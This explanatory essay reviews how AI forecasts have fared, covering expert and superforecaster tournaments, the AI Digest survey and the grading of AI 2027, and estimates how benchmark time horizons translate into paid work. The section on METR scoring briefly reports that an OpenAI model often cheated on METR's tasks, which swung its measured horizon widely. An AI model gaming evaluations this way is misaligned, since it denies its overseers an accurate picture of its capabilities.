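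The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, ending the month before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Some of its 169 participants were superforecasters, who had excellent records in earlier forecasting competitions. The others were experts on subjects such as AI, climate change or nuclear war. They answered 172 questions, and the answers to 38 of them were known by mid-2025.

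The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that the two groups had assigned to the results AI systems went on to achieve:

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
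| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The Olympiad is a contest for the world's best secondary-school mathematicians. The median superforecaster expected an AI system to win gold in 2035, about ten years too late, and the median domain expert expected it in 2030, about five years too late. Scored as a yes-or-no forecast, the superforecasters' 2.3% has a Brier score of 0.977² = 0.95, close to the worst possible score of 1.

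Over the four results together, the domain experts scored about six bits better than the superforecasters. On the same scale, a sceptic could have beaten Amodei's forecast about code by roughly one bit. The six-bit figure exaggerates the difference between the two groups, because the same advances in language models lay behind all four results. The experts did not do well either, since they gave these results an average probability of only 24.6%.

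The participants overestimated progress in some other technologies, so they weren't sceptical about technology in general. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, but the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median domain expert $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median domain expert 0.60 million. A forecaster who responded to these misses by expecting delays in every field would have done even worse on AI.

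Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and both easily beat a sample of the educated public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it did not beat the trend rule.

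The Forecasting Research Institute also found that the most accurate participants disagreed about the risk of catastrophe by 2100. A good score on questions about 2025 is therefore only a weak reason to trust someone's date for a much larger change.

### The AI Digest survey

Around the end of 2024, the website AI Digest asked people to forecast the state of AI at the end of 2025, and 421 took part. Epoch AI analysed the results. In the table, annualised revenue means a company's current rate of income projected over a year.

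| Measure | Starting value | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (extremely hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in real software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (tasks from hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research; 1 is the human baseline) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
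| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's biggest problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% |

The median of all the FrontierMath forecasts was almost exactly right, partly by luck. OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, and the best score jumped from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast was about 30% too low before the announcement and about 10% too high afterwards.

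On Cybench, many respondents thought companies would avoid publishing high scores, because a model good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Others wrote that the tasks were hard, without considering how fast scores were already rising.

SWE-bench Verified was the only one of the five benchmarks on which the median forecast was too high. Epoch AI doubted that faulty questions were the cause, but OpenAI audited 138 of the 500 problems in February 2026 and found that at least 59.4% of those, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that failed those 82 problems and solved all the rest would have scored about 84%, so the forecasters may have overestimated the quality of the test more than the ability of the models.

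The participants were far from typical. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and posts on X. About three-quarters had worked or studied in AI, most of them for five years or less. Half expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030, whereas AI researchers surveyed at about the same time put the chance of this at 50% by 2042. Three-quarters of the participants saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction.

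The group clearly overestimated only SWE-bench Verified scores and public concern, although one would expect such a group to overestimate AI more generally. Within the group, people who expected human-level machines after 2030 predicted benchmark scores slightly better than those who expected them sooner, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Two people can agree about next year's test scores and still disagree by decades about when AI will do most jobs, if one of them thinks test scores are a poor guide to whether AI can do those jobs.

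### Why revenue and public opinion were harder to forecast

Epoch AI suggests that forecasters had more good data on AI's test scores than on its effects. Benchmark scores also can't exceed 100%, so a forecaster who starts from 72% can be at most 28 points too low. A company's revenue has no such limit and can double repeatedly.

The errors on revenue and public concern went in opposite directions, so one general bias can't explain both. Some respondents expected job losses and worries about safety to make AI a leading public issue within the year. People who think about AI every day may overestimate how much other people think about it.

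They also forecast changes in OpenAI's own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that the rating for cybersecurity would rise, 65% for models acting autonomously and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. All three ratings rose. These forecasts have an average Brier score of 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time, though three outcomes are too few to conclude much. The largest error was on weapons, where respondents underestimated how much a model could help people without specialist training.

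Some respondents also gave ranges that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. For SWE-bench Verified, 87% of the ranges contained the answer, but for revenue only 58% did. So respondents were too sure of their revenue forecasts as well as wrong, although this is weak evidence because they were all forecasting the same outcome.

The revenue forecasts were too low partly because the survey's starting value was out of date. It used a figure for OpenAI from August 2024, and by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling the correct figure would still have given only $19.2 billion, whereas actual revenue was $30.4 billion, about 4.8 times the December total.

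Revenue kept beating forecasts in 2026. *AI 2027*, a scenario best known for its rapid pace of AI progress, projected that the leading company would reach $55 billion in annualised revenue during 2026. Reuters reported in August, citing one source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July.

The revenue figures are the best evidence that forecasters can underestimate deployment as well as capability, because customers have to decide to pay. But they don't measure impact, since a software firm pays Anthropic the same amount whether it releases twice as much software or none. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog objected that much of the revenue in 2026 came from pilot projects and from deals in which suppliers finance their own customers. The reader gave no figures, so it is hard to know how much of the revenue to discount. Revenue also includes chatbot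 subscriptions, which have nothing to do with agents.

### How the writers of AI 2027 graded it

Daniel Kokotajlo, whose 2021 scenario had a good record, published *AI 2027* with Eli Lifland and others in April 2025. It describes AI month by month, from clumsy agents in 2025 to systems far better than the best humans at every mental task by the end of 2027.

In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland explained that the team saw 2027 as one of the most likely years, and that Kokotajlo's median had already moved later by the time they published. The year in the title is easily mistaken for the writers' central forecast. A forecaster can consistently give 2027 a 20% chance, more than any other single year, and still think a later date is more likely than not. So if events fall behind the scenario, that doesn't prove its writers' own forecasts were too early.

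The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares events with the scenario by means of a "pace", where 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. In its simplest form,

pace = time the scenario allowed ÷ time it really took

For example, companies in the scenario reach a value of $500 billion in June 2025, two to three months after publication. OpenAI reached that value by October, after about six months. On this measure, OpenAI therefore moved at between a third and a half of the scenario's pace, depending on the day in June.

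The other measures varied a good deal:

- **SWE-bench Verified:** the scenario had 85% by mid-2025, and the best score was 74.5%.
- **Revenue:** the scenario gave the leading company $18 billion, and OpenAI reached about $20 billion.
- **Computing power:** mostly on schedule, although nobody outside the companies knows the size of the largest training runs.
- **Speeding up AI research:** well behind schedule.

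Progress on METR's time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as the team's forecasting model implied, and 0.66 times as fast as shown in the graph they had originally published, which contained an error.

Overall progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted. At that pace, a milestone predicted 24 months ahead would take 24 ÷ 0.65 = 37 months and arrive 13 months late, while one predicted six months ahead would be only about three months late. A delay in months therefore means little without the length of the forecast. *Checking in on AI-2027*, an outside assessment from the autumn of 2025, found progress only "roughly one month behind", but the predictions it checked were for August, four months after publication. If four months of predicted progress took five, the pace was 80%, and 24 months would become 30.

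### Objections to the 65%

The number depends on the averaging method. The AI Futures Project first averaged within categories such as computing power and revenue, and then across them. Averaging the 15 predictions directly gives 75%, and their median is 84%. Seven of the 15 are about computing power, which was mostly on schedule. If those seven were exactly on schedule, the other eight would average only 53%. The project's choice is reasonable because the uncertain part of the forecast is what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. But different categories would give a different pace for the same events.

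Another problem with the measure of faster research is that the team overestimated how much AI was already helping when they wrote the scenario, before METR had published its trial with experienced programmers. Suppose they thought AI was making research 20% faster in April 2025 and would make it 40% faster by December, when the true figures were zero and 20%. AI would have improved as much as they predicted, but the grade would show no progress past their starting point. In a reply to readers, the AI Futures Project called the grade "arguably" too harsh. It could also be called fair, because the starting point was part of the forecast.

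Assuming that the pace stays constant is a more serious problem. In the scenario, AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, so most of the change comes late. If that feedback is real, progress in 2025 is weak evidence about 2027. If it isn't, the later milestones could be delayed by much more than 13 months. When the team also accounted for slower growth in computing power and staff, its model put the period of fastest change between mid-2028 and mid-2030 instead of between late 2027 and mid-2029.

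### The later gradings

By August 2026 the estimate had risen, and Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) put the pace at 70–90% in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo used 75%, at which 24 months of predicted progress would take 32. Some of the rise came because they dropped the benchmark predictions for mid-2025, including the poor result on SWE-bench Verified, and the computing predictions for late 2025. Old predictions do become less informative about current progress, but the change means the 65% and the 75% aren't directly comparable. The three forecasters' largest error was about how prominent AI would be in public opinion, as it had been for some of AI Digest's respondents.

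They also tried a method that doesn't depend on the scenario. It forecasts an "automated coder", meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. Kokotajlo guessed that in August 2026 AI was making programmers at the leading companies twice as fast, a gain of 1, and that the gain doubled every five months. He assumed the automated coder would arrive when they were 20 times as fast, a gain of 19. Reaching that gain takes log₂(19) = 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the forecast is about May 2028. If programmers were only 1.2 times as fast in August 2026, the same calculation gives the spring of 2029. Nobody has measured the starting value well, so the date could be wrong by a year even if the trend is right.

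Three months later, the team moved its forecasts much earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated from these figures that AI's contribution was five months ahead of the scenario. They now expected an AI that could replace all of a company's human researchers in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. In August, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given only a 50% chance of this happening before 2029.

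METR's estimate covers one company, and METR would not have been surprised by any speed-up from 1.3 to 3 times. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, and worried that some people were overreacting. The episode is a good reason to distrust any single estimate of the pace, because faster research was one of the measures furthest behind the scenario in February, and a closely related measure was ahead of it by November.

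The State of AI Report, an annual review, makes about ten predictions for the following year and grades them in the next edition. Of 69 predictions made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% with half marks for the partly correct ones. The predictions don't come with probabilities, so readers can't tell whether 48% is lower than the forecasters should have expected.

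### Panels and drifting dates

Most forecasts of human-level AI are still unresolved, but their assumptions can prove wrong sooner. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher, published a model that estimated how much computing power advanced AI would need and when someone could afford it. In a retrospective that a reader quoted under the LessWrong copy of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Scott Alexander found that she had been close on spending and the price of computing. But she had assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year, and the real figure was about 200%. Over five years, that is the difference between a 3.7-fold gain and a 243-fold gain. Cotra had said she was least sure of this input. She later came third among the 421 people in the AI Digest survey.

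The Forecasting Research Institute has since set up a panel that it surveys repeatedly. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. Here the term means an AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming AGI arrives by 2100, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Someone who held both of the experts' median views would therefore give it a 40% chance by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5).

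Superforecasters no longer look more sceptical than experts. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that such an AI exists, while domain experts gave 9%. The comparison with the new panel is loose because the questions and participants differ. Based on recent benchmark results, the institute thinks the median expert on its new panel is substantially underestimating progress.

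Metaculus, a website that combines volunteers' forecasts, gives much earlier dates. In February 2026, about 2,000 forecasters put the chance of artificial general intelligence at 25% by 2029 and 50% by 2033, according to *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, which grades former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's predictions. By late July, the site's date for the first general AI system was October 2032, and its date for a "weakly general" one was August 2028.

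The scorecard also describes expert medians as falling from roughly 2060 to roughly 2033 in six years. This probably mixes two groups, since 2060 is close to what AI researchers predicted in 2016 and 2022, while 2033 is the Metaculus date. Predicted dates have moved earlier, but this comparison doesn't show that any one group's forecast moved by 27 years.

Kokotajlo and Lifland's forecasts became later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 within about three months. Forecasters who respond to evidence should sometimes reverse direction, but these updates are too frequent for an employer to rewrite a five-year hiring plan after each one.

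### Scored forecasts about work

Tournament organisers like questions that a published test score can settle, so most of this record is about capability. *AI 2027* is a useful exception because it also covers adoption. For 2025, it predicted that agents sold as personal assistants would struggle to find many users, that coding agents would begin to change the coding profession, and that many companies would find uses for agents despite their unreliability. The AI Futures Project judged these predictions broadly accurate, and they fit the evidence from 2025 well.

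The team had an easier task than Altman because they published three months after him, when Operator was already on sale, and did not predict that agents would change what companies produce. Still, they expected agents to have a fairly modest first year at work, even though they thought superhuman AI might be less than three years away.

The tournament's error on the Olympiad therefore doesn't justify moving an expert's date for automated offices five or ten years earlier. The experts' dates were too late for a mathematics contest, where an AI needs no access to a company's accounts and no customer has to accept its work. Nobody has yet scored enough forecasts about offices to know whether they tend to be too early or too late. The 2022 tournament includes a question about the share of people in rich countries who are working or looking for work, but its answer isn't due until 2030, and retirement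 and immigration could change that share more than agents do.

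## Finding where a date is likely to slip between test scores and paid work

Many predictions about agents at work start from a trend in test scores. The forecaster estimates when scores will reach an impressive level and assumes that paid work will change soon afterwards. The change can come later than predicted if the trend slows, the agent makes too many mistakes, the job differs from the test, the rest of the job takes as long as before, or firms are slow to reorganise. A short calculation for each cause shows roughly how many months or years it could add.

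### Extending the trend

Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners who assume advanced AI is far away should reconsider once AI can finish multi-week software projects alone. A project that takes a skilled person a month is about 167 hours of work. METR put the 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, at about 12 hours. To reach a month, the horizon must grow by a factor of 167/12 = 13.9, which is log₂(13.9) = 3.8 doublings.

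How long that takes depends on the doubling time. In January, METR (2026) gave three values: 196 days for the whole series since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. METR added a fourth in November, after giving agents much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, the horizon now doubles every 3.6 months, or about 110 days, and models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Astra came out in September, so a forecaster can also start from a 40-hour horizon then.

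| Doubling time | Month-long tasks, starting from 12 hours in February 2026 | Starting from 40 hours in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 89 days | January 2027 | March 2027 |
| 110 days | March 2027 | April 2027 |
| 131 days | June 2027 | June 2027 |
| 196 days | February 2028 | October 2027 |

The slowest doubling time gives a date only 13 months later than the fastest, because only a few doublings are left and each takes months.

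The starting values are less certain than the table suggests. METR considered any horizon above 16 hours unreliable on its earlier set of tasks, and Opus 4.6 was already close to that limit. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026), the journalist Timothy B. Lee points out that the model's interval ran from 5 to 66 hours because it solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving METR with few that could show where it would fail. With a doubling time of 110 days, a start from 66 hours puts month-long tasks in July 2026, which has already passed without them, and a start from 5 hours puts them in August 2027.

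Scoring rules can matter even more. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often cheated. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours, leaving them out gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. The highest value is 4.6 doublings above the lowest, or over 16 months of progress at the latest rate. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

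The human times are uncertain too. Of the 31 tasks in the January set that take a person eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and had estimated the rest. A blog post, ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to see how much this mattered. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size is 1.2 doublings, so it would move the forecast date for AI agents to complete month-long tasks by about four months. The blogger could not test whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong.

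A larger worry is that some doublings are easier than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, recalculated the horizons of 26 AI systems and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from two minutes to 30. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of about six minutes, so the trend since 2024 began in the range where doublings are easier. This is a good reason to distrust the 89-day doubling time for long tasks. The longer doubling time METR found in November, 110 days, is consistent with this, though METR had also changed the tasks.

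The data doesn't show when the growth will slow. METR says it has seen no sign of slowing, but notes that the early part of an S-shaped curve looks just like exponential growth. There is decent evidence for expecting the trend to last another year, but a forecast that extends it to 2032 rests mostly on assumption.

Many jobs don't require an agent with a long time horizon. METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split up, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems still count as a one-hour task. Likewise, a clerk who processes 1,600 invoices in a month is doing a six-minute task 1,600 times. The horizons of 2025 were already long enough for her work, but her employer would still have to worry about how often an agent gets an invoice wrong.

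### How mistakes add up

Suppose the agent needs twenty steps to process an invoice and gets each step right with probability *p*. If its mistakes are independent and it never corrects one, the chance that the whole invoice is right is *p*²⁰:

- At 95% per step, it is 36%.
- At 99% per step, it is 82%.
- To get 98% of invoices right, the agent needs 99.9% per step.

Both of this calculation's assumptions are usually wrong, although it is popular with sceptics and explains why an agent can look excellent in a short demonstration and then fail at most real tasks.

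Agents do correct some of their mistakes. If an agent that is 95% reliable per step notices and fixes four out of five errors, only 1% of its steps leave an uncorrected error, and its success rate on a 20-step task rises from 36% to 82%. This works best in programming, because a faulty program often stops with an error message that the agent can read. If the agent pays the wrong supplier, the payment goes through without an error message.

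Mistakes also tend to fall on the same tasks. METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks of similar length and always failed on another third. In the extreme case, all the errors come from an awkward 5% of invoices, and the agent gets the other 95% completely right. The same reliability per step can therefore give a success rate of anywhere from 36% to 95% on the whole job.

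METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5 show how far real agents are from simple compounding. The 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes. If the agent had the same chance of a fatal mistake in every minute of work, its 80% horizon would be

289 × log(0.8)/log(0.5) = 93 minutes.

METR's estimate was 27 minutes. The agent failed at short tasks much more often than compounding predicts, probably because some tasks were beyond it no matter how few steps they took. On very long tasks, it should do better than compounding predicts. At twice its 50% horizon, for example, it would succeed 25% of the time if mistakes were independent, but a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the two estimates, gives about 40%.

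A forecaster can convert the gap between the 50% and 80% horizons into a delay. Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is 10.7 times its 80% horizon, a gap of 3.4 doublings. METR finds that the two horizons grow at similar rates, so at the latest doubling time, an employer who needs an 80% success rate has to wait about a year longer than one who can accept 50%. The gap may have narrowed since. Claude Mythos Preview, tested in the spring of 2026, had an 80% horizon of about four hours, and METR put its 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. That gap is at least two doublings, or seven months.

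Most employers would want a success rate above 80% for work that nobody checks, but METR can't yet measure time horizons at those rates. It expects those horizons to follow a similar trend, though nobody has tested this.

### From the test to the job

Test tasks are tidier than paid work. Nathan Witkin's *Against the METR graph* quotes METR's own list of differences: a program scores every task, the agent never has to cooperate or compete with other agents, few tasks have a limited budget, and few involve a penalty for mistakes. Epoch AI makes a similar point about RE-Bench, METR's test of machine-learning research. The agent there gets quick feedback and has little else to work on, while a researcher at an AI company works with millions of lines of code and several projects at once.

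Lee adds that in an office it may not be clear what needs doing, and colleagues can disagree about whether someone did it well. METR measured the effect of this and found that agents performed substantially worse when it judged the whole result instead of running an automatic check.

The best evidence on the size of the gap comes from inside the AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026, November edition) estimates how often agents complete real research tasks for the company's staff without help. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

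Fitting a curve like METR's to the two groups of tasks allows a rough comparison. It gives a 50% time horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2.2 hours in October. The horizon on OpenAI's real work was doubling about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests. But the October horizon was only one-eighteenth of the working week that METR reports for the best models. At the same rate, closing that gap takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. On this estimate, agents will do half of OpenAI's week-long research tasks in the summer of 2028, almost two years after they could do half of METR's week-long tasks.

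The 21 months could easily be wrong by a year. The calculation uses only two groups of tasks, and OpenAI itself estimated their lengths and success rates. OpenAI also used several models over the period, while METR's figure is for the strongest model.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, author and investor Ramez Naam finds an even larger gap at a stricter standard. He calculates that agents reach 80% success only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI number includes his upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Estimates based on METR's tests are 41 times higher for Google and 33 times higher for OpenAI. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because the task length at which agents reach 80% success at OpenAI rose much more slowly from June to October than the tests implied.

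Part of Naam's gap arises because METR times skilled people who are new to the task. Naam accepts that someone who knows the field could be up to ten times faster. A job that takes a newcomer ten hours and an expert one hour counts as ten hours in METR's data and one hour in OpenAI's. If experts were ten times faster, the remaining gap would be only three- or fourfold. An employer with experienced staff should still plan for the whole gap, because the agent has to compete with those staff.

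As METR's time horizons rose in 2026, success on OpenAI's real tasks rose too. The direction of the trend carries over to paid work, although an employer can't use the number of hours itself. Witkin therefore goes too far when he concludes that METR's measure shows almost nothing about whether AI will replace office workers.

The type of work makes a large difference even within one company. The table combines figures from OpenAI with others in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*.

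| Work at OpenAI | Agents' success rate without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Writing the code that serves models to users | 25% |

Writing code comes last, which is odd because agents are supposed to be best at programming. Code that serves a model to millions of users has to be fast and fit a large existing system, so it is probably much less like a test problem than the code in most benchmarks. TechRadar also reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

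Some work may not follow METR's trend. In the November tests, METR asked models to design new evaluations that its researchers might use, but the researchers found none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. This works well for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, but it is harder when nobody can say what success is or when it takes months to find out.

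Models are improving at this work too. Faisal reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, whereas a year earlier every model was clearly below it. METR has too few tasks of this kind to calculate a doubling time, so anyone who gives a date for agents with good judgment is mostly guessing.

Employees also know things that nobody has written down. Suppose a lettings agency tests an AI agent on tenants' emails that the agency's written rules cover, and it answers 95% of them correctly. In practice, 30% of emails depend on unwritten knowledge, such as which landlord wants a phone call before any repair, and the agent answers only 20% of those correctly. Its success rate at work is 0.7 × 95% + 0.3 × 20% = 72.5%. A better model wouldn't help much until someone told it these things, and a new employee would have the same problem for the first few weeks.

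### The part of the job that doesn't speed up

Even a perfect agent may do only part of a job. If it makes a share *f* of the work *k* times faster and the rest takes as long as before, the whole job speeds up by

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

Computer engineers call this Amdahl's law. Consider a market researcher who spends 40% of her time writing reports and the rest interviewing customers and meeting clients. If an agent writes the reports ten times faster, her overall speedup is *S* = 1/(0.6 + 0.04) = 1.56, and her 40-hour week takes 25.6 hours. If she spends four hours checking the agent's reports, the week takes 29.6 hours and the speedup falls to 1.35.

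Making the agent faster would hardly help her. Even if it wrote reports instantly and they needed no checking, the gain would be only 1/0.6 = 1.67. If the agent could also do half of her other work at the same tenfold speed, the gain would be 1/(0.3 + 0.07) = 2.7. A forecaster should therefore give more weight to how many parts of a job agents can do than to how well they do their best part.

OpenAI's success rates give a similar result. Suppose an engineer divides her time equally between monitoring training runs, launching them and writing code to serve models. If agents take over the work they succeed at and their failures take up none of her time, she still has to do 21% of the monitoring, 65% of the launching and 75% of the coding, or 54% of her work overall. Her output rises by a factor of about 1.9, even though agents do nearly four-fifths of the monitoring.

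OpenAI researchers seem to value their agents at about this level. When the company asked them what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months, the median answer was 40% of their team. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, agents multiply each person's output by 1/0.6, or about 1.67.

Anthropic staff gave a far higher estimate. Those who used the most capable internal model told METR that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Yet METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving only 1.9 times as fast as before October 2025. By Amdahl's law, both numbers could be right if AI makes 52% of the work 12 times as fast and the rest no faster. A simpler explanation is that the staff overestimated the speedup,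 since the programmers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had saved them time when it had slowed them down.

METR saw no evidence of bottlenecks big enough to prevent further progress at Anthropic. That doesn't rule out the first explanation, because a bottleneck can limit a gain without preventing it. If 48% of the work didn't speed up, even an infinitely fast AI could only about double the overall pace.

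Demirer and colleagues found the same pattern among software developers, whose 17-fold increase in code led to only 30% more releases. Amdahl's law can understate the gain, though, because it treats the job as fixed. The market researcher could use her free time for more interviews, or her employer could sell short, cheap reports that it couldn't afford to write before. The gain could then be much larger than 1.56, but only after the firm changed what it sells and how its staff spend their time.

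### How long firms take to reorganise

*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes how slowly firms reorganised around electricity. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but by 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the power that drove machines in American factories. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half.

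A steam-powered factory had one large engine, which turned every machine through shafts and belts. Many owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the belts. This saved some fuel, but the big gains came from giving each machine its own motor. A factory could then be a light single-storey building with the machines arranged in the order the work required. But that usually meant a new building, and an owner whose old one still worked had no reason to hurry. An agent that fills in forms designed for human clerks is like the large motor with the old belts. It saves some time, but a firm that redesigned the process might not need the forms.

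Reorganising can also make a firm look less productive before it looks more productive, as Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson (2021) describe in *The Productivity J-Curve*. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a week. It assigns five of them to clean up its data and redesign its processes for agents, so output falls to 95 and measured productivity falls by 5%. Two years later the redesign is finished and the same 100 people produce 110 units a week. The five employees were building something valuable, but official statistics mostly count such work as a cost.

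Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that US productivity at the end of 2017 would have been 15.9% above the official level if statisticians had counted the hidden investment that went with computers and software. Someone who uses official data to check a claim about economic impact may therefore conclude that the impact came late partly because the data were slow to show it.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and the slow adaptation of people and organisations. Better models speed up the first stage, but the last depends on habits, training, law and management, which don't improve when a new model comes out. Where mistakes are dangerous, they expect caution to slow adaptation further. They therefore expect AI to change the economy over decades.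 By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, so the change could still be large.

The main reply is that firms can get agents through software they already use, without needing a new building, and can try one in an afternoon and cancel it a month later. AI companies' revenue supports this argument, since it exceeded even enthusiasts' forecasts. Epoch AI quotes the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models get more impressive as fast as optimists predict but more useful only as fast as sceptics predict, and suggests that revenue may be an exception.

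Adoption figures allow a rough test of a forecast date. Technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of adoption (users per non-user) grow at a steady rate. Electric motors took 20 years to go from 5% to 50%, so their odds grew by about 16% a year. The share of American firms using any kind of AI rose from 18% to 22% in about eight months, so the odds grew by about 46% a year. Half of these firms would use AI by early 2030 if that rate continued, or by 2035 if the odds grew only as fast as they did for motors.

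AI is therefore spreading faster than electric motors did, but the comparison overstates its progress, because a firm counts as an AI user if someone there writes advertisements with a chatbot, while a motor that drives a factory's machines is essential to the business. For most firms, the first use of AI is like installing a large motor and keeping the old belts. Nobody has good data on how many have begun to reorganize their work around AI, as factories did when they constructed new buildings to suit electric motors.

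The delay between test scores and paid work also differs by firm. A company founded in 2026 has no old processes to replace, so it may use agents years before an old insurer does. Predictions about the first firms to change can therefore come true long before predictions about the whole economy.

### What makes dates too late

A forecaster who adds all these delays to a slow trend can easily predict a date that is too late. Trends sometimes speed up because someone invents a better method. GPT-4, released in March 2023, had a horizon of 3.5 minutes. At the long-run doubling time of 196 days, the horizon would have reached about 80 minutes by August 2025, but METR estimated 214 minutes for GPT-5, released that month. Progress was about nine months ahead of the old trend.

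Much of the difference probably came from reasoning models. OpenAI released its first, o1, in 2024. A forecaster in 2023 could have known that some new method might arrive, but not which one or when, and so should have given a wider range of early dates instead of projecting a single faster trend.

Even people who measure AI professionally have underestimated its progress. In *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a METR staff member describes forecasts they made for 2026 when the best measured time horizon was about five hours. The long-run trend implied somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February, and the forecasts looked much too conservative within about a month. By November the horizon was about a working week, twice what the trend had implied.

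AI may now also be speeding up its own development. If Anthropic's models keep improving 1.9 times as fast as before, capabilities that a forecaster in October 2025 expected in 24 months would arrive in less than 13. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and attributes most of it to AI. But Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration.

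Outsiders can't easily decide between them. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that the company redacted the most important evidence, saying it could help competitors. Faster research would also bring forward only the date when agents are capable of the work. An auditor would still have to approve an agent, and the agent would still have to learn details such as which landlord wants a phone call.

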